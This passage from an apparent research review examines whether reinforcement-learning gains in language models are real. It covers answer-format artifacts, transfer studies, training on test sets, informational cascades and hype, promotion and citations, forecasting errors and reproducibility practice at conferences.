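The fixed extractor might favour one kind of model, so two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being shown which model had written them or the correct answer. A third settled their disagreements. Where the fixed extractor had found a letter, the readers chose the same one in 98.6 per cent of cases. They also found answers that it had missed, and these were more often correct for the RL models. Based on the answers they found, the format share was 77 per cent, which leaves a gain of about 5 points in the answers. All three readers were Claude models and might make the same mistakes, and no person has checked the responses.

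### How far the 82 per cent reaches

The figure applies to outputs that Lyu generated with Lyu's own prompts, not to the gains that developers have published. Nearly all of the format gain came from extractors that look for a box first, most of which are not normally used to score these tests. For the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also accepts letters in the text, the share was 56 per cent. SimpleRL-Zoo used a script based on that extractor and reported an MMLU gain of 18.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On Lyu's outputs with the boxed prompt, the trained model scored 31.8 points above the base model if only boxed answers counted, 3.8 points above it under the fixed extractor and 12.2 points below it under the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. None of these results reproduces the published gain, so it is not yet known how much of that gain is due to format.

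The share also depends on the prompt. In a pilot with a different instruction, it was only 31 per cent for that pair on MMLU. But most of the remaining gain came from the RL model stating an answer at all, which the base model often failed to do.

The result was very different for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, the second of which is the model whose reasoning Wen and colleagues had marked. The reported gain averaged about 10 points over nine comparisons, and only 2 per cent of it was format gain. The base model boxed nearly all its answers when asked, and the RL model seldom did so unasked, so an extractor had little difference to pick up. Before generating these outputs, Lyu had declared that a format-gain share below 40 per cent would restrict the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. One pair is not enough to tell whether size, the training recipe or the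 base model made the difference. The result is still decent evidence that training on mathematics can improve answers on other tests, although those tests contain some mathematics too.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by RLVR and the other by imitating a larger model's correct solutions. The table gives average scores on three groups of four tests each.

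| Tests | Before training | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL in the middle row, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

RL therefore appears to transfer widely, while imitation damages simpler skills such as following instructions. Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. On an instruction-following test, the RL model's token probabilities differed only slightly from the base model's (a KL divergence of 0.019, where 0 means no change). The KL divergence was 0.283 for a second imitation model, which had learned from shorter solutions. In one example, an imitation model asked to write a resignation email kept inserting words like "Wait"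 that belong in a mathematical solution.

Some of the low scores, though, look like failures to extract the model's answers. The base model got 10.7 per cent on ACPBench, a set of multiple-choice planning questions, well below what guessing should earn. RL raised this to 65.4. That test accounts for two thirds of the RL model's gain in the middle row, and without it RL raises the average from 36.6 to 46.2. The imitation model scored 2.3 per cent on HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains made-up facts. Guessing would get about half of these right, so it is more likely that the scoring program could not find the model's answers than that the model had forgotten how to judge facts.

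The paper's summary measure makes such cases worse. The Transferability Index divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

A relative gain is the increase divided by the starting score, so ACPBench alone counts as a gain of 511 per cent. Calculated from the published scores, the RL model's index is about 84 with ACPBench (the paper prints 79.6) and 15 without it. The imitation model's index drops from about 86 to roughly zero. RL still comes out ahead without ACPBench, but the evidence for wide transfer is much weaker. The strongest evidence is from programming, where the RL model rose from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent and the imitation model fell to 21.9. The answers there are programs, so putting a letter in a box cannot improve the score.

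Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 released models. In their main comparison, all six RL models had a positive index on other reasoning tests, and five of them also did on the simpler tasks. All nine imitation models had a negative index on the simpler tasks. However, all the RL models started from base models, while seven of the nine imitation models started from versions already trained to follow instructions. A base model has more to gain from learning to state its answers clearly, so the different starting points may explain part of the contrast.

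### Training on one subject at a time

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They compared each of 18 released RL models with the model it was trained from, on 16 tests of mathematics, code and knowledge-based subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other domains.

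Individual models varied widely around these averages. Six of the 18 improved outside their domain, one by 24 points, while three fell by 23 to 28 points. The extremes look suspicious here too. One model trained on mathematics and code dropped from 64 to 7 per cent on TabFact, which asks whether a table supports a statement. Another model's starting version scored 4 per cent on the same test and its RL version 65. Because the test has only two possible answers, neither 7 nor 4 per cent can be a fair measure of what a model knows. When the scoring fails to read a model's answers, it can evidently produce false losses as well as false gains.

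Released models also differ in their data and training methods, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain (mathematics, code or knowledge). Overall, none of the three improved significantly outside its own domain. Mathematics training raised scores by 3.1 points in mathematics and lowered them by 1.8 elsewhere, and the gap widened with longer training.

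Results outside the trained subject varied. The model trained on mathematics improved at code, from 17.5 to 20.3 per cent on one programming test, but got worse on knowledge questions. It lost 7 points on a finance test and 3 on a medical one, while its scores on three other knowledge tests changed by 2 points or less. The model trained on knowledge questions did worse on the knowledge tests and better in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that gains stay in the trained subject. Each condition had only one training run.

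Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. Both gains were statistically significant. They count this as another failure to generalise because the gap between the two gains was about as large as before, although the smaller gain is still transfer in the ordinary sense.

### Where the two studies disagree

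The two papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Huan and colleagues mainly ask whether RL transfers better than imitation, and they count any gain above zero as transfer. Hu and colleagues ask whether the gain in other domains matches the gain in the trained domain. If a model trained on mathematics improves by 6 points in mathematics and 1 point in law, Huan and colleagues would count the law gain as transfer, but it would fall short of Hu and colleagues' standard.

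The two studies also started from different models. Huan and colleagues trained a raw 14-billion-parameter model that had a lot to learn about presenting answers. The controlled experiment by Hu and colleagues used a much smaller model that could already do this, so it had less room to improve its format. Size may matter too, but neither study varied it alone.

In both studies, mathematics training improved performance on code. For subjects that depend on knowledge, the controlled results range from a modest gain in the 14-billion-parameter model (2.6 points on a medical exam) to a small loss in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The claims that RL on mathematics improves reasoning in general and that RL gains do not transfer are therefore both too strong. Rescoring the stored outputs of both studies with a second extractor would probably narrow the range.

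### Training on the test itself

Even within one subject, a score on unseen questions may reveal less than it seems to. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another directly on its test set, then tested both on the test set. Their Oracle Performance Gap is the relative advantage of the copy that had practised on the test:

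$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P(M_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{test}}) - P(M_{\text{train}}, D_{\text{test}})}{P(M_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{test}})}$$

$P(M, D)$ is the accuracy of model $M$ on the questions in $D$ with one attempt each. One would expect a clear advantage, as for a student who has seen the exam. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct there was almost none:

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on training set | RL on test set | OPG |
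|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (competition mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

The gap stayed below 2 per cent with another RL algorithm, another model family and three further subjects. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish real generalisation from pattern matching.

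Successful learning would also produce a small gap. If a model learns a method that works on any problem of a certain kind, it doesn't matter which of those problems it practised on. Cobbe and colleagues rightly interpreted a similarly small gap in CoinRun as generalisation. The model gained 5 points on MATH problems it had never seen, so something it learned did carry over.

The comparison also assumes that training on the test gives an upper limit, which is doubtful for RL. After training on the MATH test problems, the model still failed 26 per cent of them. It was rewarded for correct answers but never shown a worked solution, so it had little chance to memorise solutions it had never produced. Imitation did show a large gap on MATH, 64.2 per cent against 42.0, but both scores are below the 68.8 per cent the model achieved before any training, so imitation is a poor standard for how large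 the gap should be.

What RL taught may also have been easy to pick up from almost any problems of the same type. A tenth of the MATH training set was enough to reach 73.6 per cent. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave every model, including the base models, a round of RL on the test questions without the correct answers before comparing them. When they split MATH500 in half and trained on one half, the models did about equally well on both. According to Lyu's summary, the lead of RL models such as SimpleRL-Zoo's over their base models largely disappeared after this extra RL. This suggests that a short period of practice with the type of task can supply most of the same gain. It does not mean that the original RL had taught nothing, since the base models had now received RL as well.

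A near-zero gap can therefore result from either a poor benchmark or successful learning. Interpreting it requires knowing the score before training and how much room was left for improvement. GSM8K, at 92 per cent, has little room left. MATH has more, but if training on a tenth of the data gives nearly the same score as training on all of it, the test is not much use for ranking training sets.

The average can also hide a gap between trained and new problems. Chen and colleagues sorted mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a model only on the hardest. Its score on those problems rose from 52 to 64 per cent. On new problems of the same level, another version of the model, trained on the same data, scored 52.5 per cent, against 50 before training, a difference of one question. The researchers chose the two versions by different criteria, so the comparison is rough,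 but the result looks much more like ordinary overfitting than the overall figures do.

They also trained a model on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems and tested it on problems that were less and less similar. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar. With 80 problems per group, that loss amounts to two problems and could easily be chance. The overall decline is more believable, because the gains shrank steadily as the problems became less similar, both in this model and in a smaller one.

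In another test, problems came with an invented rule, such as defining average speed as time divided by distance. A model trained with RL on MATH scored 74.8 per cent on ordinary problems and 41.2 per cent on the altered ones, and in the published examples it used the familiar rule instead of the new one. Chen and colleagues interpret this as recitation rather than reasoning. But they give no score for the model before RL, and it may already have made the same mistake.

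## How enthusiasm spreads among researchers

Rescoring a model's answers or rerunning a baseline takes time, and many researchers hear of a result before anyone has done either. The seven RL papers whose baselines Chandak and colleagues questioned had each drawn between 100 and more than 3,000 likes on the social network X, and between 50,000 and more than 500,000 views. The claims therefore had a large audience, but it is unclear how many people believed them, because a like can express agreement, surprise or an intention to read the paper later.

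Hype is confidence that grows faster than the evidence. Suppose a researcher gives a new training method a 50 per cent chance of working. She then reads about an experiment whose result is twice as likely if the method works as if it doesn't, which should raise her confidence to 67 per cent. If she instead sees five posts about the experiment and counts each as a separate experiment, she will reach 97 per cent, which is 30 points more than the evidence supports.

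Growing excitement about a result is justified when the evidence for it has also grown. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture deserved immediate attention because anyone could check it. Publicity is separate from enthusiasm among researchers. A press release can accurately describe a well-supported result, and researchers can talk each other into unwarranted confidence without one.

### Informational cascades

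People can also converge on a mistake when each of them reasons correctly, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a training method, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, such as the result of a quick trial, and sees earlier people's decisions but not their signals. Suppose each signal is right two times in three, and people toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

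The first person follows her own signal. If the second person's signal agrees with her choice, he does the same. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. Now suppose both adopt the method and the third person's own trial goes badly. A good method leads to two adoptions with probability

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{3} = \frac{5}{9}$$

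and a bad one with probability

$$\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{2}{3} = \frac{2}{9}$$

The two adoptions therefore favour the method by 5 to 2. The third person's bad trial counts 2 to 1 against it, which leaves odds of 5 to 4 in favour, so he adopts it anyway. He would have done the same after a good trial, so the fourth person learns nothing from his choice. She and everyone after her are in the same position he was, a situation called an informational cascade.

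If the method is bad, the first two signals are both wrong one time in nine. Another one time in nine, the first signal is wrong, the second is right, and the coin toss goes the wrong way. When cascades that start later are included, the chance that everyone ends up adopting a bad method is two in seven, or 29 per cent. A person relying on one trial would be wrong 33 per cent of the time, so the agreement of a thousand people is hardly more reliable than one person's opinion. If just 101 people had shared their signals and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in 1,000.

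Someone who understands the model would be 71 per cent confident in the method after two adoptions and no more confident after the next thousand, because the later adopters are only following the earlier ones. Hype arises when an observer mistakes those later adoptions for independent judgements and becomes overconfident.

A cascade rests on few signals, so a little public evidence can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for signals that are right 75 per cent of the time, with each public signal no more accurate than one person's private trial. Without public evidence, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. This rises to 86 per cent if an average of one further signal becomes public along the way, and to 98 per cent with an average of ten.

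A respected leader can make a consensus less informative. If the first person to decide is slightly better informed than the others, everyone copies her from the start, and the consensus reflects only her information. The economists expected something similar in science, where few people can check the evidence for every major theory and a theory's acceptance may depend on the reputation of its first supporters.

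This is a model, not a finding about RL researchers. Researchers can read each other's papers, run the code and argue, so they share their evidence as well as their decisions. They may also follow a trend for other reasons, such as getting jobs or interesting reviewers. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a habit maintained by such rewards becomes more stable as more people join, whereas a cascade stays fragile. If a research fashion survives good public evidence against it, something other than a cascade is probably sustaining it.

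### Does attention bring citations?

We can count how often others cite a paper after it receives attention, although we cannot observe researchers' private signals. In *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (2024), Weissburg, Arora and colleagues studied Aran Komatsuzaki and a user called AK, who regularly post new papers to large audiences on X. The data cover more than 8,000 papers shared between December 2018 and October 2023. The researchers matched most of these with a control paper from the same year and conference or journal, on a similar topic and by authors with similar citation records.

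The papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the controls. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The ratios are 1.7 and 2.6, so the abstract's "2-3 times higher" slightly overstates the ratio for AK, who shared most of the papers.

Half of the papers appeared in the influencers' posts within a day of going online, so the influencers can't have chosen those papers for citations they already had. They might still have picked papers that would have done well anyway. To check this, Weissburg and colleagues compared the peer-review scores for 939 of the matched pairs and found no significant difference between shared papers and controls.

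They also used the review scores to adjust their estimate. Let $Y$ be the share of papers with many citations and $N$ the share with high review scores. The estimated effect of sharing is

$$(Y_{\text{shared}} - N_{\text{shared}}) - (Y_{\text{control}} - N_{\text{control}})$$

A post on X should not change a paper's review score, so any score advantage among shared papers must come from something else, and the formula subtracts it. Before this adjustment, shared papers had a 19-point higher chance of being in the upper half for citations and a 9-point higher chance of being in the top tenth. The adjusted effects were smaller but still clearly above zero.

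The adjustment assumes that any hidden difference between the papers affects review scores and citations equally. A surprising claim or a famous employer could easily raise citations more than review scores. Weissburg and colleagues lacked reliable enough data to account for employers, and they acknowledge that they cannot settle the question of cause without a randomised trial.

In *Effects of Research Paper Promotion via ArXiv and X* (2025), Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz examined more than half a million publications. ArXiv is a public server where researchers can post papers before peer review. For computer science conference papers, they estimated that early posting on arXiv brought 21.1 ± 17.4 extra citations over five years and promotion on X brought 44.4 ± 8. For physics articles, the estimates were 3.9 ± 1.1 and 6.9 ± 3.5. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that word of mouth plays a larger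 part in computer science. The estimates come from existing records, and researchers probably put more effort into promoting the papers they expect to succeed.

### Accidents and randomised trials

A paper's position in arXiv's daily announcements provides a better test of whether visibility raises citations. Papers are listed in order of submission, and some reach first place because their authors timed the submission, while others do so by accident. *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2009) found that the median citation count for astrophysics papers in first place was 83 per cent higher overall, and 44 per cent higher for those there by accident. In two branches of theoretical particle physics, the accidental boosts were 38 and 71 per cent. Accidental placement has nothing to do with a paper's quality, so this is good evidence that visibility alone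 can raise citations.

Randomised trials of social media posts have mostly found no such effect. *Acta Neurochirurgica*, a neurosurgery journal, promoted 89 randomly chosen articles with one post each and left 88 unpromoted. After two years, the promoted articles averaged 5.35 citations and the others 7.09, according to *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published spread, runs from about 5 fewer citations to 1 more, which rules out a large benefit. But the posts did not increase visits to the articles either, so the trial can't show whether a post that does attract readers leads to more citations.

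*The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* describes a trial of 162 articles in which promotion increased online attention, but the median article in both groups had one citation after a year. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) state their result in their title, *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. By contrast, *Promoted papers keep pulling ahead* (2026) discusses a randomised trial by Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach in which promoted papers were still pulling ahead of the others after 36 months.

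These trials covered other fields and other kinds of promotion, so they neither confirm nor refute the estimates for machine learning. A specialist journal's post may mostly reach people who would have seen the article anyway, whereas AK's followers include many researchers who might write the next paper on the same subject. Attention plausibly raises citations in machine learning, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

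Citation counts do not measure belief, because researchers also cite papers they dispute. Anyone who disputes the gains from random rewards, for example, has to cite *Spurious Rewards*. Posts about a paper do not measure belief either. *Interpreting "altmetrics"* (2015) mentions a finding that retracted papers receive more mentions on Twitter (now X) than other papers, which suggests that some of the attention is critical.

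### Words that promise more than the experiment

Wording can also make a claim sound stronger. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticised "suggestive definitions", technical terms whose everyday meaning implies something nobody has argued for. Their examples include techniques named "curiosity" and "fear", the second from an RL paper that Lipton co-wrote. A reader who learns that an agent has "intrinsic fear" may think this means more than a term in its training objective.

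The term "human-level" has drawn a similar objection. A well-known paper reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer, but the program classified images that resembled its training data, while dermatologists have to deal with any case a patient brings in. The word "reasoning" carries the same risk in RLVR research, where researchers usually measure the share of correct final answers.

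Speculation can turn into accepted fact through repetition. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network. The paper that introduced it attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", without defining the term precisely enough to test the explanation. Although later work suggested that the explanation may be wrong, another paper called internal covariate shift a "well-known" problem. This resembles a cascade because later authors repeated a conclusion without adding evidence, but one example cannot show how common this is.

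They describe their account of the causes as speculation. Reviewers may let weak arguments pass when the results are strong. Newspapers like hints of human-level performance, and investors sometimes fund a start-up on the basis of a single paper. In Lipton's experience, media coverage helps attract those investors. The two authors say it's hard to tell whether careless language causes the investors' interest or results from it.

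They also take seriously an argument against stricter standards. The 2012 paper that set off the boom in deep learning combined several techniques without testing each one, and some later proved unnecessary. The results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for every test might have done the field more harm than good. This is a good reason to publish early, but a weaker one for stating an untested explanation as fact, because adding "we have not tested this" takes almost no effort.

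### What RL researchers get credit for

In *Towards Deployable RL*, Mannor and Tamar (2023) called the hype about RL, their own field, "largely unjustified by the facts" and blamed several research habits. They wrote that nearly every paper has to show some advantage on a popular benchmark, while researchers almost never report failures. They added that a single impressive result can discourage further work by making a problem look solved. They noted that a simple two-dimensional maze game from Procgen was still unsolved.

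Unreported failures can make the published evidence misleading even when no team exaggerates its own result. Suppose 20 teams each test a worthless idea, and each has a 5 per cent chance of getting a convincing result by luck. The chance that at least one team does so is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. If only successful teams publish, readers will see any favourable results but none of the failures.

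Mannor and Tamar also point out that results depend on a team's computing power and skill at tuning, and propose that papers report a "weight class" based on computing power. Their essay is an opinion piece by two experienced researchers. To avoid blaming colleagues, they gave no examples or references for the habits they criticize, so readers cannot check how widespread those habits are.

Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning*, interviewed 108 researchers about dealing with hype, explaining technical work and the pressure to publish. They report that researchers' writing practices now include making videos and posting on social media. Such interviews can show which pressures researchers experience, but they cannot establish how much those pressures change the claims in papers,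 or whether RL differs from the rest of the field.

### RL as a promise and as a tool

People disagree about RL partly because they expect different things of it. In *Three seasons of RL*, written around 2023, Nathan Lambert and Thomas Krendl Gilbert distinguish three views of RL: a metaphor for general intelligence, a tool for improving a particular system, and a framework for thinking about systems that change the behaviour they respond to, such as video recommenders.

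The metaphor was prominent after Google bought DeepMind in 2014. At a 2016 conference, David Silver of DeepMind showed a slide that read "DL + RL = AGI", meaning that deep learning and RL together would produce artificial general intelligence. By 2023, many people saw language models as the main path to that goal and RL as one of the tools for improving them. Lambert and Gilbert describe these changes as participants in the field, without surveying opinions, but their distinction between RL as a metaphor and RL as a tool is useful. A robot that learns to walk through RL is evidence that RL works as a tool, but someone who already believes the slide may take it as evidence for the metaphor, which needs far more support.

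Enthusiasm rose again with the reasoning models of 2025. *RL in Name Only?* refers to "growing hype" about reasoning abilities attributed to RL after the release of DeepSeek-R1. Such swings would fit the fragile cascades of the economists' model, but they would also fit researchers changing their minds for good reasons, because DeepSeek-R1 and its successors were new evidence. The dates alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

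### Corrections

A correction can stop a cascade only if people hear of it. Some individual cases suggest that corrections spread less readily than the claims they correct. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a paper that carefully limited its claim of human-level performance to one image-classification task. Popular articles kept saying that such programs surpassed human abilities, even after other researchers had shown that the programs relied on misleading cues. Coverage of Google's chip-design method in 2026 likewise mostly left out the unfavourable tests.

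These cases may have become well known because the corrections failed, so they cannot show what usually happens. The extra attention to retracted papers doesn't settle the question either, because people may have posted about the original claim, the retraction or both. A proper test would take many claims that were later corrected and compare, within the same group of readers, how many saw each claim and how many saw its correction.

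One disadvantage of corrections is that they are usually harder to summarise. "Random rewards raise the score by 21 points" fits in a headline. The better-supported statement is that random rewards beat a sensible prompt by 6 to 8 points, on one model and one test whose questions the model had probably seen before. Follow-up research does examine such conditions. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from several surprising RL claims, including the one about training on a single example, and observed that it was still unclear when they hold.

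### Sceptical slogans

The cascade model also applies to rejection. If a method is good and each signal is right two times in three, everyone ends up rejecting it in two cases out of seven. Dismissing a method because respected colleagues have dismissed it adds no more evidence than adopting it because they have adopted it.

Negative results also lose their conditions as they spread. Yue and colleagues limited their main conclusion to current RL methods, but "RL cannot teach a model anything new" is easier to repeat. *RL in Name Only?*, whose title could also serve as a slogan, argues that the usual mathematical description of language-model training simplifies the problem so much that solving it hardly requires RL. If that is right, a simpler algorithm might do the same job, but the training could still improve the model.

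Sceptical judgements about RL can quickly become outdated. In a January 2023 essay, Mannor and Tamar described RL as uneconomical to deploy and reported a general feeling that it was not meeting expectations outside games. They qualified their assessment with "at present". Quoting them now without the date leaves out that they were writing before RL became a standard part of training reasoning models.

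### Why forecasts could be too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results and found that most groups' forecasts were too low, although one might expect them to be too high if researchers often overstate their results. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

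Todd's own forecasts were among the more ambitious. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53 per cent a year before that.

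In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

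The errors are not fully independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. It did, so everyone who had expected a slowdown was wrong on several benchmarks at once. This is strong evidence that people underestimated progress in this period, but weaker evidence that they always underestimate AI. Some cautious forecasts were also right. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. He thinks his own forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

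Forecasters can underestimate progress even when papers overstate their results, because a forecast of a benchmark score is about the best system anyone builds, while a paper's claim is usually about what one method adds. Suppose 100 papers each claim a gain of 10 points, but 92 of the methods add nothing and the other 8 add 5 points each. Laboratories try them all and combine the 8 that work, for a gain of 40 points. Forecasters who expected 20 points would have predicted only half the gain, even though all 100 papers overstated their results.

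Real methods seldom add up so neatly, and progress also comes from larger models, more data and more computing power. Todd lists RL as one of four drivers, alongside training on more text, letting models think for longer and building better software around them. A score of 94 per cent on FrontierMath is therefore not evidence that a 2025 paper with a weak baseline was right. But anyone who forecast from such papers that AI progress in mathematics was about to stall was wrong.

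## How claims are checked by reproduction

Researchers can check a claim about reinforcement learning by rerunning the original team's code, training the system again, rewriting the method from scratch or trying it on new tasks. These checks catch different errors, so it matters what the researchers changed.

### Four ways to check a result

A reproduction reruns the original code on the original data, while a replication tests the same claim with new runs, new code or new data. Usage varies, though. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reserves "replicable" for results that hold on different data and calls a result "robust" if it holds under a different analysis, such as rewritten code. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) does not distinguish between reproducibility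 and replication.

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original code | Missing files, broken programs, published numbers that the code does not produce | Weak baseline, lucky seed, contaminated test |
| Repeat the experiment with new runs | Lucky seeds, selective reporting of runs | Weak baseline, bugs in the shared code |
| Rebuild the method from its description | Bugs in the original code, details that the paper left out | Design flaws that the description carries over |
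| Test the claim in new conditions | Overfitting to one benchmark, dependence on one model | Which part of the method caused the gain |

An exact rerun of a paper's code repeats any bad baseline in it, such as the default prompt in *Spurious Rewards*. A rerun can even succeed without repeating the experiment. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that a script may recreate a table from numbers the original authors saved earlier.

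Rebuilding a method without the original code is a stricter test, but a failure is harder to interpret. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, the researcher Edward Raff described attempting this for 255 papers and succeeding with 162. According to Pineau and colleagues, he reproduced 85 per cent of results when the original authors helped and 4 per cent when they did not reply. Many of the failures may therefore have come from incomplete descriptions, although authors who trusted their results may also have been more willing to help.

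A failure in new conditions does not refute the original result, but it does limit how widely the claim applies.

### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

In *Reproducible, Reusable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Pineau (2018) surveyed 50 RL papers from that year. Ninety per cent gave all the settings for their own method, but only 60 per cent did so for the baselines. About 55 per cent linked to code, 20 per cent explained how the team chose its settings, and 5 per cent tested for statistical significance. She proposed a checklist covering such items, and NeurIPS made it compulsory for submissions in 2019.

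The conference also introduced a code policy and a reproduction challenge. The conference expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers that presented a new algorithm. About 75 per cent of accepted papers linked to code in their final versions, up from less than half the year before. For the challenge, volunteers from 73 institutions, many of them students doing course projects, signed up to reproduce 173 accepted papers, and reviewers assessed 84 of their reports. The organisers did not give papers a single reproducibility score because most of the findings were too detailed to reduce to one.

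The checklist answers were not always reliable. Authors said they had provided code for about 40 per cent of submissions, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5 per cent of those. For 36 per cent of submissions, authors answered that error bars did not apply, although only 9 per cent were mainly theoretical. About a third of reviewers found the answers useful. Papers with code also received higher review scores, but careful teams may be more likely both to share code and to write good papers. Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the quality of the work.

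Later data suggest that the checklist had little effect on code sharing. Coakley and colleagues used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code rose by about 5 percentage points a year both before and after the checklist. But the share that described the computing hardware had been rising by 0.8 points a year and then rose by 11.7. The checklist may have affected what authors reported more than what they released, though other changes in the field could also explain the difference.

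### What conferences require in 2026

NeurIPS still makes the checklist compulsory but only encourages authors to submit code, according to its handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026). It tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. Authors can therefore meet the rules without making it possible for others to rerun their experiments. Among other large conferences, AAAI and IJCAI introduced checklists in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR has invited an optional reproducibility statement since 2022.

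NeurIPS has also made the long-running Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge a track of its 2026 conference, according to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. The track accepts papers that confirm earlier results as well as papers that fail to reproduce them. All papers must first pass review at a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The track gives researchers some credit for reproduction work, which Mannor and Tamar thought the field undervalued.

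A smaller conference, STAI-X 2026, checked accepted papers before publishing them. Dong and colleagues had an AI agent examine 133 tables and figures from 36 papers, guided by what the authors said their code could reproduce. The check succeeded for 48 and failed for 85. The agent did not recommend asking the authors for anything in 68 of the failures, since private data or very long computations can also prevent a successful check. Human reviewers approved 20 requests for clarification or repair, covering problems such as missing code and discrepancies between code and paper. They eventually closed all 20, although some results remained unverified.

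### What released material makes possible

Outsiders can test a trained model with other prompts, more attempts or new problems if its weights, the numbers that make up the network, are released. To measure what RL added, they also need the weights from before RL training. They can't tell from either set of weights whether a second training run would turn out the same way.

Shared code makes that second run possible and reveals details that a paper omits, like the ones that accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. Some researchers objected to Pineau and colleagues that sharing code also spreads its mistakes. This is a good reason to rewrite important methods independently, but having the original code makes it much easier to find out why two versions give different results. Some teams also objected that their data were confidential. Pineau and colleagues suggested that these teams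 add results on a public dataset, as outside experts later asked Google to do for its chip layouts.

Individual outputs, meaning the full text of every answer, take the least computation to check because a researcher can score them again in minutes without running the model, as Lyu did to measure format gain. They also show which questions changed from wrong to right, which gives a more precise estimate of a gain than two overall percentages. They cannot show how the model would have answered a different prompt. For agents that play games, the equivalent is a list of scores from every run, which anyone can use to calculate a bootstrap interval.

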